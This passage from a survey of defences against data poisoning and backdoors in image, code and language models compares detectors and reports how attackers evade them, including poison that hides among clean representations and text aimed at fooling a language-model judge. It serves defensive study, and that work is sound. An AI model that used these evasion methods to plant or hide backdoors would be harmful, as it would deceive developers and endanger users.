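SPECTRE failed on some other combinations of labels. In three tests with 125 poisoned pictures and a more varied trigger, it found no poisoned pictures in two tests and one in the third. In one of these tests, the backdoor worked on 53% of test pictures before the defence and 67% afterwards. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had merged the clean and poisoned representations in a layer before the one they examined. They did not test this, but if they are right, checking several layers might help.

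### When the groups do not separate

Qi and colleagues found that the latent separability assumption held for a wide range of existing attacks. They then showed that an attacker who knows about these defences can plant a working backdoor without the usual separation, even with no control over how the victim trains the model.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) reports the clearest failure of spectral signatures. The researchers tested ten pairs of image categories, each with 800 clean and 100 poisoned pictures under the target label. The poisoned pictures had correct labels and no visible trigger. The researchers gave the detector the target label and had it remove 135 pictures per pair. It found none of the poisoned pictures in eight pairs, and 55 and 8 in the other two. Removing 135 of the 900 pictures at random would have caught about 15 per pair,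 so the detector did worse than chance in nine of the ten pairs.

Saha and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of separation between poisoned and clean pictures. Their training setup probably contributed. They retrained only the final layer of a pretrained network, so training on the poisoned data left the internal representations unchanged and could not amplify the trigger in them.

Spectral signatures also worked less well on datasets other than CIFAR-10. *PiDAn* tested the method by removing the 15% of pictures with the highest scores. This caught less than half of the poisoned pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and less than 30% in a set of German traffic signs. The backdoors still worked at high rates after retraining.

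Combining two detectors does not necessarily catch more poisoned records. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* includes a rule that flags a record only if both methods flag it. This can reduce false alarms, but the detection rate cannot exceed that of the weaker method.

### Code and language models

Software companies increasingly use models that write or summarise code, and these models learn from public code that almost anyone can contribute. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested spectral signatures on models that summarise Python programs. The backdoors made a model give the same reassuring summary whenever a trigger appeared in the code. The trigger was fixed, varied at random, or adapted to each program. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1%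 of the data was poisoned.

Earlier work on code usually scored records along the top 10 directions instead of one. Le and colleagues compared this setting with the best of the 28 settings they tried. The percentages below show how often the backdoor still worked after suspect records were removed and the model was retrained.

| Trigger | Poison | Common setting | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
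| Always the same | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Always the same | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Always the same | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Random variations | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random variations | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Random variations | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adapted to each program | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted to each program | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted to each program | 10% | 39% | 14% |

The good results at 1% are consistent with the separation condition because the settings in the comparison removed 10% or 15% of the data. That was at least ten times as much as the attacker had poisoned, so the detector could catch most of the poison without ranking it especially high. A defender would also have to choose a setting without knowing how much of the data was poisoned. At 1%, backdoors still worked 98% of the time on average when the detector used three or fewer directions, and 11% of the time when it used ten or more. At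 5% and 10%, using fewer directions worked slightly better.

The detection rate poorly predicted whether a backdoor survived. If 10% of the data is poisoned and a detector catches 90% of the poison, about 1% of the data is still poisoned, which was enough for a successful attack in these tests. Le and colleagues found that the share of clean records in the remaining data was a better predictor. Researchers can calculate that share because they planted the poison themselves, but a defender with real data cannot.

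They also tested a newer model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. With 1% of the data poisoned and settings chosen for that amount, the adapted trigger still worked 12.5% of the time, the randomly varied one 50%, and the unchanging one 100%. These weak results suggest that settings tuned on older models may not carry over to newer ones.

Newer methods are designed to work without the trial model or without labels. Before fine-tuning begins, *GradSentry* (2026) screens the data by calculating how each record would change the output layer of an already trained language model. The method is based on the assumption that a clean record would change the layer mainly in a few established directions, while a poisoned record would change it in many.

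*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) checks a finished model for contamination by measuring shifts in its internal representations on a set of unlabelled prompts. The method distinguished contaminated models from clean ones almost perfectly when 1% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, even though harmful text did not appear in the models' answers until contamination passed 7.5%. A developer could use this warning to hold back a model, but would need another method to find the poisoned records.

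## Finding poisoned records by how they affect training

An attacker who knows that curators look for outliers among a model's representations can design poisoned records that don't stand out there. But the records must still change what the model learns, or the attack fails. Some detectors therefore measure a record's effect on training. They track how well the model fits each record during training, disrupt ordinary patterns to see what the model still learns, or estimate how the model's predictions would change if it trained without the record.

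### How a record's loss changes

Image classifiers usually train on the whole dataset many times, and each pass is an *epoch*. A record's loss measures how wrong the model's prediction is for that record. Saving the loss at every epoch gives one curve per record.

An earlier defence assumed that poisoned records have unusually low losses early in training because triggers are easy to learn. Gao, Peng and colleagues found this rule unreliable in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (NDSS security conference, 2025). On CIFAR-10, poisoned pictures had lower losses than clean ones when the trigger was a white square that changed the label of any picture. They often had higher losses when the trigger worked only on airplanes, and always did with Narcissus, a clean-label trigger that imitates features of the attacker's chosen class.

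Gao and colleagues' own method, Telltale, is for curators who buy records from many contributors and want to clean a dataset once before selling it. It examines how the losses fluctuate:

1. Train an ordinary model and save each record's loss at every epoch.
2. Discard the epochs before the model's loss on separate validation data levels off. In most of the 120-epoch runs, this left about the last 30.
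3. Compress each curve with a small neural network to reduce noise.
4. Apply a *Fourier transform*, which breaks the curve into waves of different frequencies and gives the size and timing of each.
5. Group records that lie close together. The clustering program, DBSCAN, doesn't need a fixed number of groups, so it can leave a clean dataset as one.

Without the Fourier transform, the detection rate in one test fell to 83% and the false alarm rate rose to 40%.

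Telltale detected 97% to 99.9% of the poisoned pictures for four triggers that came with changed labels, and wrongly flagged at most 0.23% of the clean ones. Some of the poisoned pictures it missed were harmless. For one trigger, the backdoored model didn't give the attacker's label to 40 of the 67 missed pictures. The Narcissus attack needed only 25 poisoned pictures among 50,000. Telltale found 24 of them but also wrongly flagged about 300 clean pictures.

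Telltale also worked on audio, short texts, and a model that estimates people's ages from photographs. According to the paper's abstract, the detection rate was at least 95.52% and the false alarm rate at most 0.61%, but the tests in the paper include a detection rate of 94.65% and a false alarm rate of 1.97%.

Gao and colleagues did not test large language models, which are a harder case. These models often see each pretraining document only once or a few times, so there is no long curve to analyse. A developer could save copies of the model during training and measure every document's loss on each copy. Measuring a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text, so using 30 copies would take about ten times as much computation as a single pass of training.

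### Training on deliberately wrong labels

The defender, unlike the attacker, controls the training. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, argue that most detectors waste this advantage by training a model just as the attacker expects. A model whose only job is to expose poison doesn't have to be accurate. Their method, *confusion training*, deliberately makes it inaccurate:

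1. Train a network on the suspect data in the usual way.
2. Collect a small set of records without triggers, such as photographs the defender took, and let the network label them.
3. Replace those labels with random wrong ones. Continue training on these records and the suspect data together, giving the wrong labels more weight. Draw new wrong labels at every step so that the network can't memorise them.
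4. Remove the suspect records with the highest losses, which are mostly clean, and repeat the process on the rest. The share of poison rises with each round.
5. Flag the suspect records whose labels the final network still predicts.

At each step, the training program minimises

[loss on suspect records + (λ − 1) × loss on deliberately mislabelled records] / λ

where λ is greater than 2, so the wrong labels count for more than the suspect data.

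The poisoned stop signs have a yellow square and the label "speed limit". The defender constantly changes the labels on its own photographs of stop signs, to "yield" or "no entry" for example, so the network can no longer learn what a stop sign looks like. None of those photographs contains a yellow square, so their labels don't contradict the link between the square and "speed limit". As a result, the network gets most clean records wrong but still predicts the labels that the poisoned records carry.

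Qi and colleagues tested 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on German traffic signs. Confusion training detected at least 94% of the poison in every case, with false alarm rates of 3.5% or less. SPECTRE, the strongest of the representation methods, found none of the poison in four of the nine traffic-sign attacks. Confusion training also detected over 99% of the poison in ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and in a dataset of 600,000 descriptions of software files, with a false alarm rate of 3%.

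Those results on CIFAR-10 required 2,000 clean pictures. With only 250, the false alarm rate reached 21% for one attack, though models trained on the remaining data were still about 92% accurate. Two of the four network designs tested often failed. When the trigger was a rotation of the picture instead of an added mark, the detection rate fell to 84%.

The method assumes that a network can still learn the trigger after it has lost the ordinary patterns. Narcissus probably violates this assumption, because a trigger that imitates the features of a class may become useless once those features no longer predict the label. Gao and colleagues compared confusion training with Telltale on CIFAR-10:

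| Test | Detected by Telltale | False alarms, Telltale | Detected by confusion training | False alarms, confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 96% | 0.6% | 12% | 8.3% |
| Trigger that works on one class only | 98% | 0.5% | 97% | 2.4% |
| Poison designed to hide among clean representations | 95% | 2.0% | 93% | 4.9% |
| No poison | – | 1.2% | – | 6.6% |

Telltale's developers ran this comparison, and they may have gotten worse results from confusion training than its own developers did. Qi and colleagues, who developed confusion training, measured a false alarm rate of 2.2% on clean CIFAR-10 data. This possible difference doesn't explain the large gap on Narcissus as easily.

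### How predictions would change without a record

The most direct way to measure a record's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the two models' predictions. Doing this for every record would take as many training runs as there are records. An *influence function* estimates the result from a single trained model:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training record and z′ is the output under investigation. The *gradient* ∇L(z) lists how the loss on z responds to a small change in each parameter, and ∇L(z′) does the same for z′. H is the *Hessian*, a table of how the gradient of the average training loss changes as each parameter changes. Multiplying by its inverse accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. A large positive score means that removing z would raise the loss on z′, so z helped to produce that output.

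To see how the estimate works, suppose the training data is the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model predicts the same number every time. If the loss is half the squared error, training settles on the mean, 3.2. An investigator wants to know which record did most to bring the prediction close to 8. The gradient for each number is the prediction minus that number, so it is −4.8 for the 8 and −6.8 for the 10, and H is 1. The score of the 10 is therefore −4.8 × −6.8 = 32.6. Dividing by the number of records gives the predicted effect of removing the 10, a rise of 6.5 in the loss on the 8. The true rise is 9.6, because the mean would fall to 1.5. For removing the 2, the formula predicts a fall of 1.2, and the true fall is 1.4. The formula ranks the two records correctly but underestimates both changes, because it calculates the effect of giving a record slightly less weight and extrapolates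 from that to removing it.

H is impossible to compute for a large model, because with a billion parameters it would have 10¹⁸ entries. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, also list theoretical problems. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. The effect of removing one record can be smaller than the random variation between two training runs. Measuring records one at a time can also hide the effect of a group. If 250 poisoned documents teach the same trigger, removing one leaves 249, and the backdoor will probably work as well as before.

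Practical methods replace H with something simpler or leave it out. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three of them on language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the text and another without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. Then they took examples that only the first model got right and checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the pattern or fact. Up to 86% of those sentences did for the pattern in "there are few cars". The best result was about 51% for two other patterns, 30% for words like "himself", and 35% for facts.

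Many of the other high-scoring sentences were related to the question. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, most mentioned only one of the two places. Such sentences could help explain how a model learned the fact, but someone looking for poison would have to read many harmless records. A keyword search did better than influence functions on "himself" and equally well on one other pattern. Sindlinger and colleagues also report an earlier test on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the top 500 only 30% to 55% of the time.

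### Is it a trigger or a natural feature?

Even a perfect measure of influence would not show whether a record was malicious, because nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) supports this with two examples from ImageNet.

In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to classify other pictures as cats when someone added a hat. A picture of a cat in a hat is plausible and correctly labeled, so a detector that flagged the altered pictures would also have to flag real photographs of cats in hats.

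In the other, they changed nothing in the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else could make the model classify the picture as "tennis ball". Anyone can exploit this like a backdoor, although no attacker planted it. The difference between the hat and the ball is in how the dataset was made, and a program given only the finished dataset has no access to that history.

Every detector therefore relies on an assumption that some attack can violate. Some assume that the trigger is small, but an attacker can use a larger one, such as a hat. *Inverse self-paced learning*, an earlier defence by Jin and colleagues, assumes that training on poisoned records doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. Clean-label poison can violate this, because its pictures may be correctly labelled, good examples of their class.

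### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues prefer an assumption that an attacker can't violate without weakening the attack. They assume that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the dataset. A feature is anything that an input either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. To measure its strength, they define g(k) as the model's average output on records with the feature when the training data contains exactly k other records with it. The output is a number that says how strongly the model favours the record's label over the alternatives. The feature's strength is the gain from one more such record:

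s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

One more picture of a rare dog breed helps a model recognise that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. Grass is a weak feature, because one more picture containing it changes little. For a trigger, g must be low with no poisoned records and high with all of them, or the backdoor would not work, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if another feature with the same number of records were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the attacker's.

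The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the algorithm searches for a group of records that strongly support one another:

1. Train many models, each on a random half of the dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small image classifiers for each experiment.
2. For each record z, find a set of weights w_z(i), one for every training record i, so that adding up the weights of the records in a random half predicts the output on z. The weight w_z(i) estimates how much including record i raises that output.
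3. Look for the group G with the greatest estimated strength, which is the average over all z in G of

   [mean of w_z(i) for i in G] − [mean of w_z(i) for i outside G]

4. Checking every possible group would take far too long, so start with a random group and swap records in and out as long as the strength increases. Do this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes.
5. Give each record a score based on how often it ended up in the final groups. Remove the 10% with the highest scores and retrain.

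Khaddaj and colleagues proved that the best group of the right size contains all the poisoned records and no others if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than every other feature and the weights predict the outputs accurately. The proof does not cover the swapping search, which may miss that group.

The table shows four of the eight CIFAR-10 attacks on which the algorithm was tested. Each percentage is the share of pictures with the trigger that a retrained model classified correctly, so a higher number means a weaker backdoor.

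| Attack | No defence | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed labels, 1.5% poisoned | 20% | 31% | 86% | 85% |
| Changed labels, 5% poisoned | 11% | 13% | 85% | 84% |
| Clean-label, altered pictures, 5% poisoned | 42% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Clean-label, only a trigger added, 10% poisoned | 52% | 72% | 71% | 85% |

The algorithm brought accuracy on pictures with the trigger to between 83% and 85% in all eight tests. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from about 87% to about the same range, partly because the algorithm removed many clean records. Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in six of the eight tests, but it left a substantial backdoor after the last attack in the table. The newer algorithm's advantage is consistency, but it requires 100,000 training runs.

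The assumption failed in one test. When 5% of the pictures were poisoned, a random half of the data contained so many poisoned pictures that a few more or fewer made no difference. The backdoor's measured strength was therefore close to zero, although it worked very well. Khaddaj and colleagues solved the problem by training each model on 30% of the data. Because they knew where the poison was, they could see that the first measurement had failed. A real defender would have to try several sizes, each with its own training runs, and decide which result to believe.

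An attacker might also use a trigger weaker than the strongest natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the natural feature is then the better trigger. This makes sense if the defender wants to remove whatever makes the model easiest to manipulate, but it is less convincing if the defender wants to stop a particular attacker. A backdoor that works one time in five can still do harm, and a natural feature such as tennis balls may not produce the result the attacker wants.

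A clean dataset also has a strongest feature, so the algorithm would still remove 10% of the data. By the paper's definition, it would be likely to remove examples of a rare dog breed. A person would have to look at the highest-scoring group to decide whether it was an attack.

### Tracing a bad output to its records

An investigator who has already seen a model misbehave doesn't have to search for unknown triggers. The investigation can start from the bad output:

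1. Save the input and the output.
2. Score the training records by their influence on that output.
3. Read the highest-scoring records and remove those that seem responsible.
4. Retrain the model and check whether the behaviour has gone.

The last step is essential because the scores can be wrong. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the data.

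*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested the scoring step on a fine-tuned language model. Of the 5,000 training instructions, 5% began with the trigger "TY" and were paired with a response whose sentiment had been altered. Methods that compared gradients performed poorly, apparently because the poisoned and clean examples were so similar. The paper's own method, which traces gradients through the model's internal representations, identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. The test used one simple trigger and a small dataset, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on millions of varied records.

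Results also depend on how the investigator measures the bad behaviour. Most methods use the loss on the whole output, although only part of the output may be bad. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a classifier simple enough for influence to be computed exactly, and found that different measures of the same prediction ranked the training records differently. Two methods can therefore disagree even when both calculate influence correctly. *Concept Influence* (2026) lets the investigator choose any measure of behaviour that varies smoothly with the model's parameters.

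For a backdoor, one sensible measure would be the difference between the bad output and the normal output to the same prompt. Sindlinger and colleagues used a similar contrast between correct and incorrect sentences, and two of their four grammatical patterns were hard to trace without it. A keyword search for anything unusual in the prompt would be a sensible first step, since it takes little computation and could find a fixed trigger immediately.

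The computation required is no longer a serious obstacle for fine-tuning data. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, after about an hour of processing on eight H100 chips. Their method leaves out the Hessian, computes gradients only for the last four blocks of the network, and compresses each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. It is a simplified version of LoRIF, which they report has worked on models with 70 billion parameters.

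They first tried the method on models that gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples by how closely their gradients matched those of the harmful answers. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% for a Qwen model, where chance would give 50%. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the secure examples would catch about 22% of the insecure ones for Mistral and 2.5% for Qwen. Such scores can show that a group of records is suspect, but they can't reliably identify individual records.

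Reddy and colleagues also removed the 20% of Tulu 3 whose gradients best matched those of unsafe responses, and trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on the rest. An automated attack that tries to make models answer harmful requests succeeded up to 22% less often against these models than against models trained on the full dataset. The models kept most of their other abilities and improved at some. This is good evidence that the scores are informative, but the filter removed nearly 190,000 examples, and an investigator looking for a few hundred poisoned ones would need a much more precise ranking.

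Pretraining data is harder to trace. Computing a full gradient for every document takes about as much computation as training on all of them once, so researchers often score only a sample, such as the five million sentences Sindlinger and colleagues drew. A random sample of five million documents from a dataset of 260 million would include only about five of 250 poisoned ones. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) avoids computing a separate gradient for each record. It adjusts one copy of the model to make the output more likely and another to make it less likely, then compares the two copies' losses on the training records. This still requires running every record through both copies.

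Another approach is to judge records in groups, which may help when many poisoned records have the same effect. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a paper on tracing malicious code suggestions, describes a 2022 method by Shan and colleagues that repeatedly clusters the training records and eliminates some until it identifies the poisoned ones.

Tracing can begin only after someone has noticed a bad output, and a well-hidden backdoor may not produce one until the attacker uses it. The investigator also needs the training data, but the developer may not have kept it, and a company that only downloaded the model never had it. A ranking may also lead to accusations against whoever supplied the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. Retraining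 without the supplier's records to see whether the behaviour disappears would give much stronger evidence than a ranking.

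## Screening text with classifiers and language models

Before training, a curator has no bad model output to trace back to the data that caused it. Most software that screens text at this stage scores one record at a time. Developers built much of it for other purposes, such as raising a model's test scores or keeping out violent content, so whether it removes poisoned text depends on how the attacker wrote it.

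### Quality classifiers

A *quality classifier* scores how closely a document resembles writing that the curator considers good. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of ways to filter web text, built one with fastText, a simple and very fast program that classifies text mainly by its words:

1. Collect examples of good writing. These included forum posts paired with their top-voted answers.
2. Collect ordinary web pages for contrast.
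3. Train the classifier to tell the two groups apart.
4. Score every document by the probability that it belongs to the good group, and keep those above a chosen percentile.

A classifier trained this way learns what a popular explanation looks like, and a false explanation can look the same.

Other curators use a language model's ratings to define quality. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to rate web pages for educational value, then trained a classifier to imitate those ratings. The resulting filter cut 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

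Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-QuRating*, added a score for factual accuracy. They had GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of excerpts and choose the more accurate one. A smaller model then learned to give each document a score s such that

probability that GPT-4.1-mini prefers document j to document i = 1 / (1 + e^(sᵢ − sⱼ))

A document that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead raises the chance to 95%. On new pairs, GPT-4.1-mini chose the higher-scoring document 91.7% of the time, averaged over accuracy and five other criteria. The smaller model therefore imitates GPT-4.1-mini well, but GPT-4.1-mini compared the documents using only two excerpts and a written rubric. The accuracy scores of preschool materials fell into two groups, perhaps because some were fairy tales, which a strict accuracy filter would delete.

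Zhang and colleagues found that the FineWeb classifier gave Poison Fountain's faulty text a slightly higher average score than real web text. Most of the service's text imitates technical documentation, which the classifier may score as educational. The complete filtering pipelines they tested removed very different amounts of the text, but none removed it because of its errors.

### Safety classifiers

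A *safety classifier* checks text for a forbidden kind of content, such as instructions for making weapons. Many developers use one to check a chatbot's messages, which it must do quickly. Screening training data is less urgent, so a developer can use a slower and more capable classifier. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, gives the example of running the 1-billion-parameter LlamaGuard in a product and the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma on the training data.

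A safety classifier can catch poison only if the text itself is harmful. It could flag the answers to harmful requests in one of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, but not the examples that switched a model from English to German.

### Perplexity

Researchers use perplexity to measure how much damage poisoning does to a model, but curators can also use it to score the training text itself. A trusted language model goes through a text and assigns each token a probability p based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens,

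perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens))

If the model gives every token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. Unlike a count of unusual words, perplexity depends on word order, so a scrambled sentence has a higher perplexity than the original.

Gibberish has a high perplexity, and it also stands out in a count of unusual words. Random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 have a perplexity of about 100,000 or more. Suppose one of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents has 250 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by 650 random ones. Its overall perplexity would be about 9,400, which almost any threshold would catch.

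A short trigger is harder to find because the ordinary text around it brings the average down. Five random tokens in an otherwise ordinary 900-token document raise its perplexity only from 20 to 21. In a 50-token window, the same five raise it to 47. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that scoring whole texts was ineffective, and proposes splitting each text into two chunks and scoring them separately. The method flags a text if either score is unusually high, or if the gap between the two is outside the normal range for clean texts. It is meant for documents that a chatbot looks up while answering a question, but a curator could apply the same test to training records.

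Perplexity screening misses fluent falsehoods because a false sentence can be as easy to predict as a true one. Suppose an attacker changes "unsafe" to "safe" in a 500-token article about taking a drug during pregnancy, and the original article has a perplexity of 20. Even if the model assigns the new word a probability 50 times lower than the old one, the article's perplexity rises only to about 20.2, which is far less than the usual variation between articles.

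Text written by a language model can have lower perplexity than human writing. Zhang and colleagues measured a median perplexity of 31 for Poison Fountain's text and 42 for real web text, so a filter that deleted the pages with the highest perplexity would tend to remove real pages first. It would also remove poetry, tables and text in languages that the scoring model handles poorly.

### Language-model judges

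A *language-model judge* is a general-purpose language model that receives a record with written instructions and labels the record as suspect or not. Because the instructions are ordinary prose, a curator can check for problems that a keyword list can't detect, such as an answer that doesn't fit its question.

A judge that sees one record at a time can still miss a pattern. One customer-service reply that recommends a particular bank is unremarkable, but 300 of them would suggest a campaign. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested a judge that works in two stages to deal with this:

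1. Draw 1,000 records from the dataset and have the judge describe any suspicious themes, such as an odd word that keeps appearing or unexplained praise for one company.
2. Give the judge every record in the dataset along with the list of themes, and remove the records that match.

The judge, GPT-5.1-mini, was given no information about the attack. When the trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick", it caught every poisoned record and wrongly flagged 6% of the others. Draganov and colleagues attribute these false alarms to records that lacked the trigger but showed other kinds of bad behaviour. On a clean dataset, the judge flagged 7.8% of the records, which would be about 4,100 in a dataset of 52,000. A simple comparison of word frequencies also caught every "BadMagick" record, with no false alarms, so detecting a trigger this crude doesn't require a judge.

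The first stage works only if the sample contains enough poison to form a theme. If 250 of 52,000 records are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 will contain about five. If 50 are poisoned, there is a 38% chance that the sample contains none. If 250 of 260 million documents are poisoned, the chance that the sample contains any is about 0.1%. Sampling each website or contributor separately would help, because an attacker's records would make up a larger share of the sample from the source the attacker used.

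Judges also make mistakes about individual records. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same criteria that human reviewers had used to find errors in Poison Fountain's output. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the reviewers scored 0.92 with one another, while the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the reviewers' verdicts. Three models flagged about the right share of documents as faulty, but flagged different ones from the reviewers. The models agreed more closely with the reviewers on invented functions and false facts than on faulty logic, which requires following the whole document to detect. The test didn't include the strongest models of 2026, which may do better but would cost more to run.

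An attacker can also add instructions or claims aimed at the judge to a record, such as a statement that a reviewer has already approved it. The curator can tell the judge to treat the record only as material to examine, but this does not guarantee that it will.

In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that quality filters remove many openly harmful fine-tuning records but keep some harmless-looking ones that still make a model less safe. Furukawa and Oprea, and Draganov and colleagues, also report that screening missed most of the fluent, on-topic poison in their tests, including poison that left no visible sign in any single record.

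### What it costs to screen a dataset

The cost of a judge depends mainly on how much text it processes. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge costs 50 cents per million tokens, that each record comes with 500 tokens of instructions, and that the answer is a single word. The record lengths are also assumed.

| Dataset | Records | Tokens per record | Tokens processed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
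| Small fine-tuning set | 52,000 | 300 | 42 million | $21 |
| Tulu 3, a large fine-tuning set | 939,343 | 1,000 | 1.4 billion | $700 |
| Pretraining set of 260 billion tokens | 260 million | 1,000 | 390 billion | $195,000 |
| Pretraining set of 15 trillion tokens | 15 billion | 1,000 | 22.5 trillion | $11 million |

A stronger judge, or one that writes out its reasoning before answering, could easily cost ten times as much. Even then, screening either fine-tuning set would cost less than many companies spend on a small engineering team in a day. The largest AI companies could probably afford to screen a pretraining set too, but few universities or nonprofit curators could. Garrod and colleagues consider screening hundreds of millions of documents too expensive and too slow to be practical.

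A classifier trained to imitate a judge is much cheaper to run than the judge itself. Garrod and colleagues scored 322 million documents in about 2,300 H200 GPU-hours. The FineWeb classifier took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours to score 15 trillion tokens, or about $18,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. But a classifier can learn to recognise only what appears in the judge's sample. Garrod and colleagues used a sample of 200,000 documents, which would probably miss all 250 poisoned documents in a set of 260 million. The classifier could then learn only general signs of bad text.

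A curator can also save money by using cheap filters to choose which documents the expensive ones examine. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a pipeline that removes text related to biological weapons from pretraining data. A program first searches each document for words on a blocklist. Only documents with at least two of these words go to a classifier, which decides whether to remove them. The great majority of documents never reach the classifier.

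A judge could be a third stage. If the filters passed on 1% of the 260 million documents, the judge would examine 2.6 million of them for about $2,000 instead of $195,000. But the judge can't catch poison that the filters miss, so the detection rates multiply. If the filters and the judge each catch 90% of the poison that reaches them, the pipeline catches 81% overall and leaves about 48 of 250 poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues' attack failed even with 100, though a different attack might need fewer.

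The method suits a known subject such as biological weapons, because the curator can list the words that experts use. It is weaker against a secret trigger, because the curator doesn't know which words to list. There, the curator could send the judge whatever other checks find suspicious, such as pages with comment sections, groups of near-copies, or documents with one stretch of very high perplexity. A well-written false article on an ordinary website might have none of these signs.

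### Medical misinformation and knowledge graphs

False medical articles are a good test of screening because they can be fluent, relevant and free of any trigger. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted such articles in a training dataset to test their effect on a model. PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of the study, says even a small amount of medical misinformation could produce models that endanger patients.

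The dataset was The Pile, a widely used text collection that includes medical papers. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers used AI to generate 150,000 medical articles in 24 hours. In one experiment, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. The increase was modest, but it required no secret trigger, so an ordinary patient's question could produce harmful content. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team's senior researcher works, reports that common medical benchmarks did not reveal which models had been poisoned.

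The researchers then developed a check based on a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as links between items, such as "insulin – treats – diabetes". A program can compare the claims in a text with these links and flag any that the graph does not support. NYU Langone reports that the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content that poisoned models generated and ran in nearly real time on consumer hardware. It screened the models' outputs after training and did not remove any false articles from the training data.

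The same kind of check could in principle screen training text, because a claim can be looked up regardless of who wrote it. The program would also have several chances to catch an article that contains several false claims. If it had only a 50% chance of catching each false claim, independently of the others, it would flag about 97% of articles that contained five.

Honest articles would raise more false alarms for the same reason. If the program wrongly flagged 1% of true claims, an honest article with 30 claims would have a 26% chance of being flagged. Medical pages often repeat a false claim in order to refute it, and a program that ignored the context would flag them. The program could also flag new discoveries that the graph doesn't yet contain, and if the graph were outdated, it could accept advice that doctors have since abandoned.

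These errors matter more in training data, where bad text is much rarer than in the output of a poisoned model. At 500 tokens per document, the 2,000 false articles were about one in 100,000 documents. Suppose 5% of the documents, or 10 million, were medical, and the program caught 91.9% of the false articles but wrongly flagged 1% of the other medical documents. It would flag about 1,840 false articles and 100,000 good ones. A curator could cheaply send all of these to a judge, which seems a better use of the graph than deleting them automatically. The approach is most promising for subjects with settled, well-catalogued facts, such as drug interactions, and would help little with political news.

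### Rewriting records instead of deleting them

Deleting a suspect record also deletes any useful information in it. A curator can instead have a language model rewrite the record to try to remove the poison and keep the rest. Paraphrasing may remove a trigger that depends on exact wording, and a model told to make text safe may replace a harmful answer with a refusal.

In *Be Kind, Rewrite* (May 2026), Halloran and Bhatt tested this on fine-tuning data. For each record, their program finds the most similar examples in a collection of trusted, harmless text. An 8-billion-parameter model then rewrites the record using those examples and a set of safety instructions. The program rewrites every record, so it doesn't have to detect the poisoned ones first.

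The experiments included five backdoor attacks on each of four models. They also included poison without a trigger, using 5,000 examples, 2% of them malicious. The table shows how often the trained models complied with harmful requests, averaged over the four models.

| How the data was rewritten | Backdoor attacks | Poison without a trigger |
|---|---|---|
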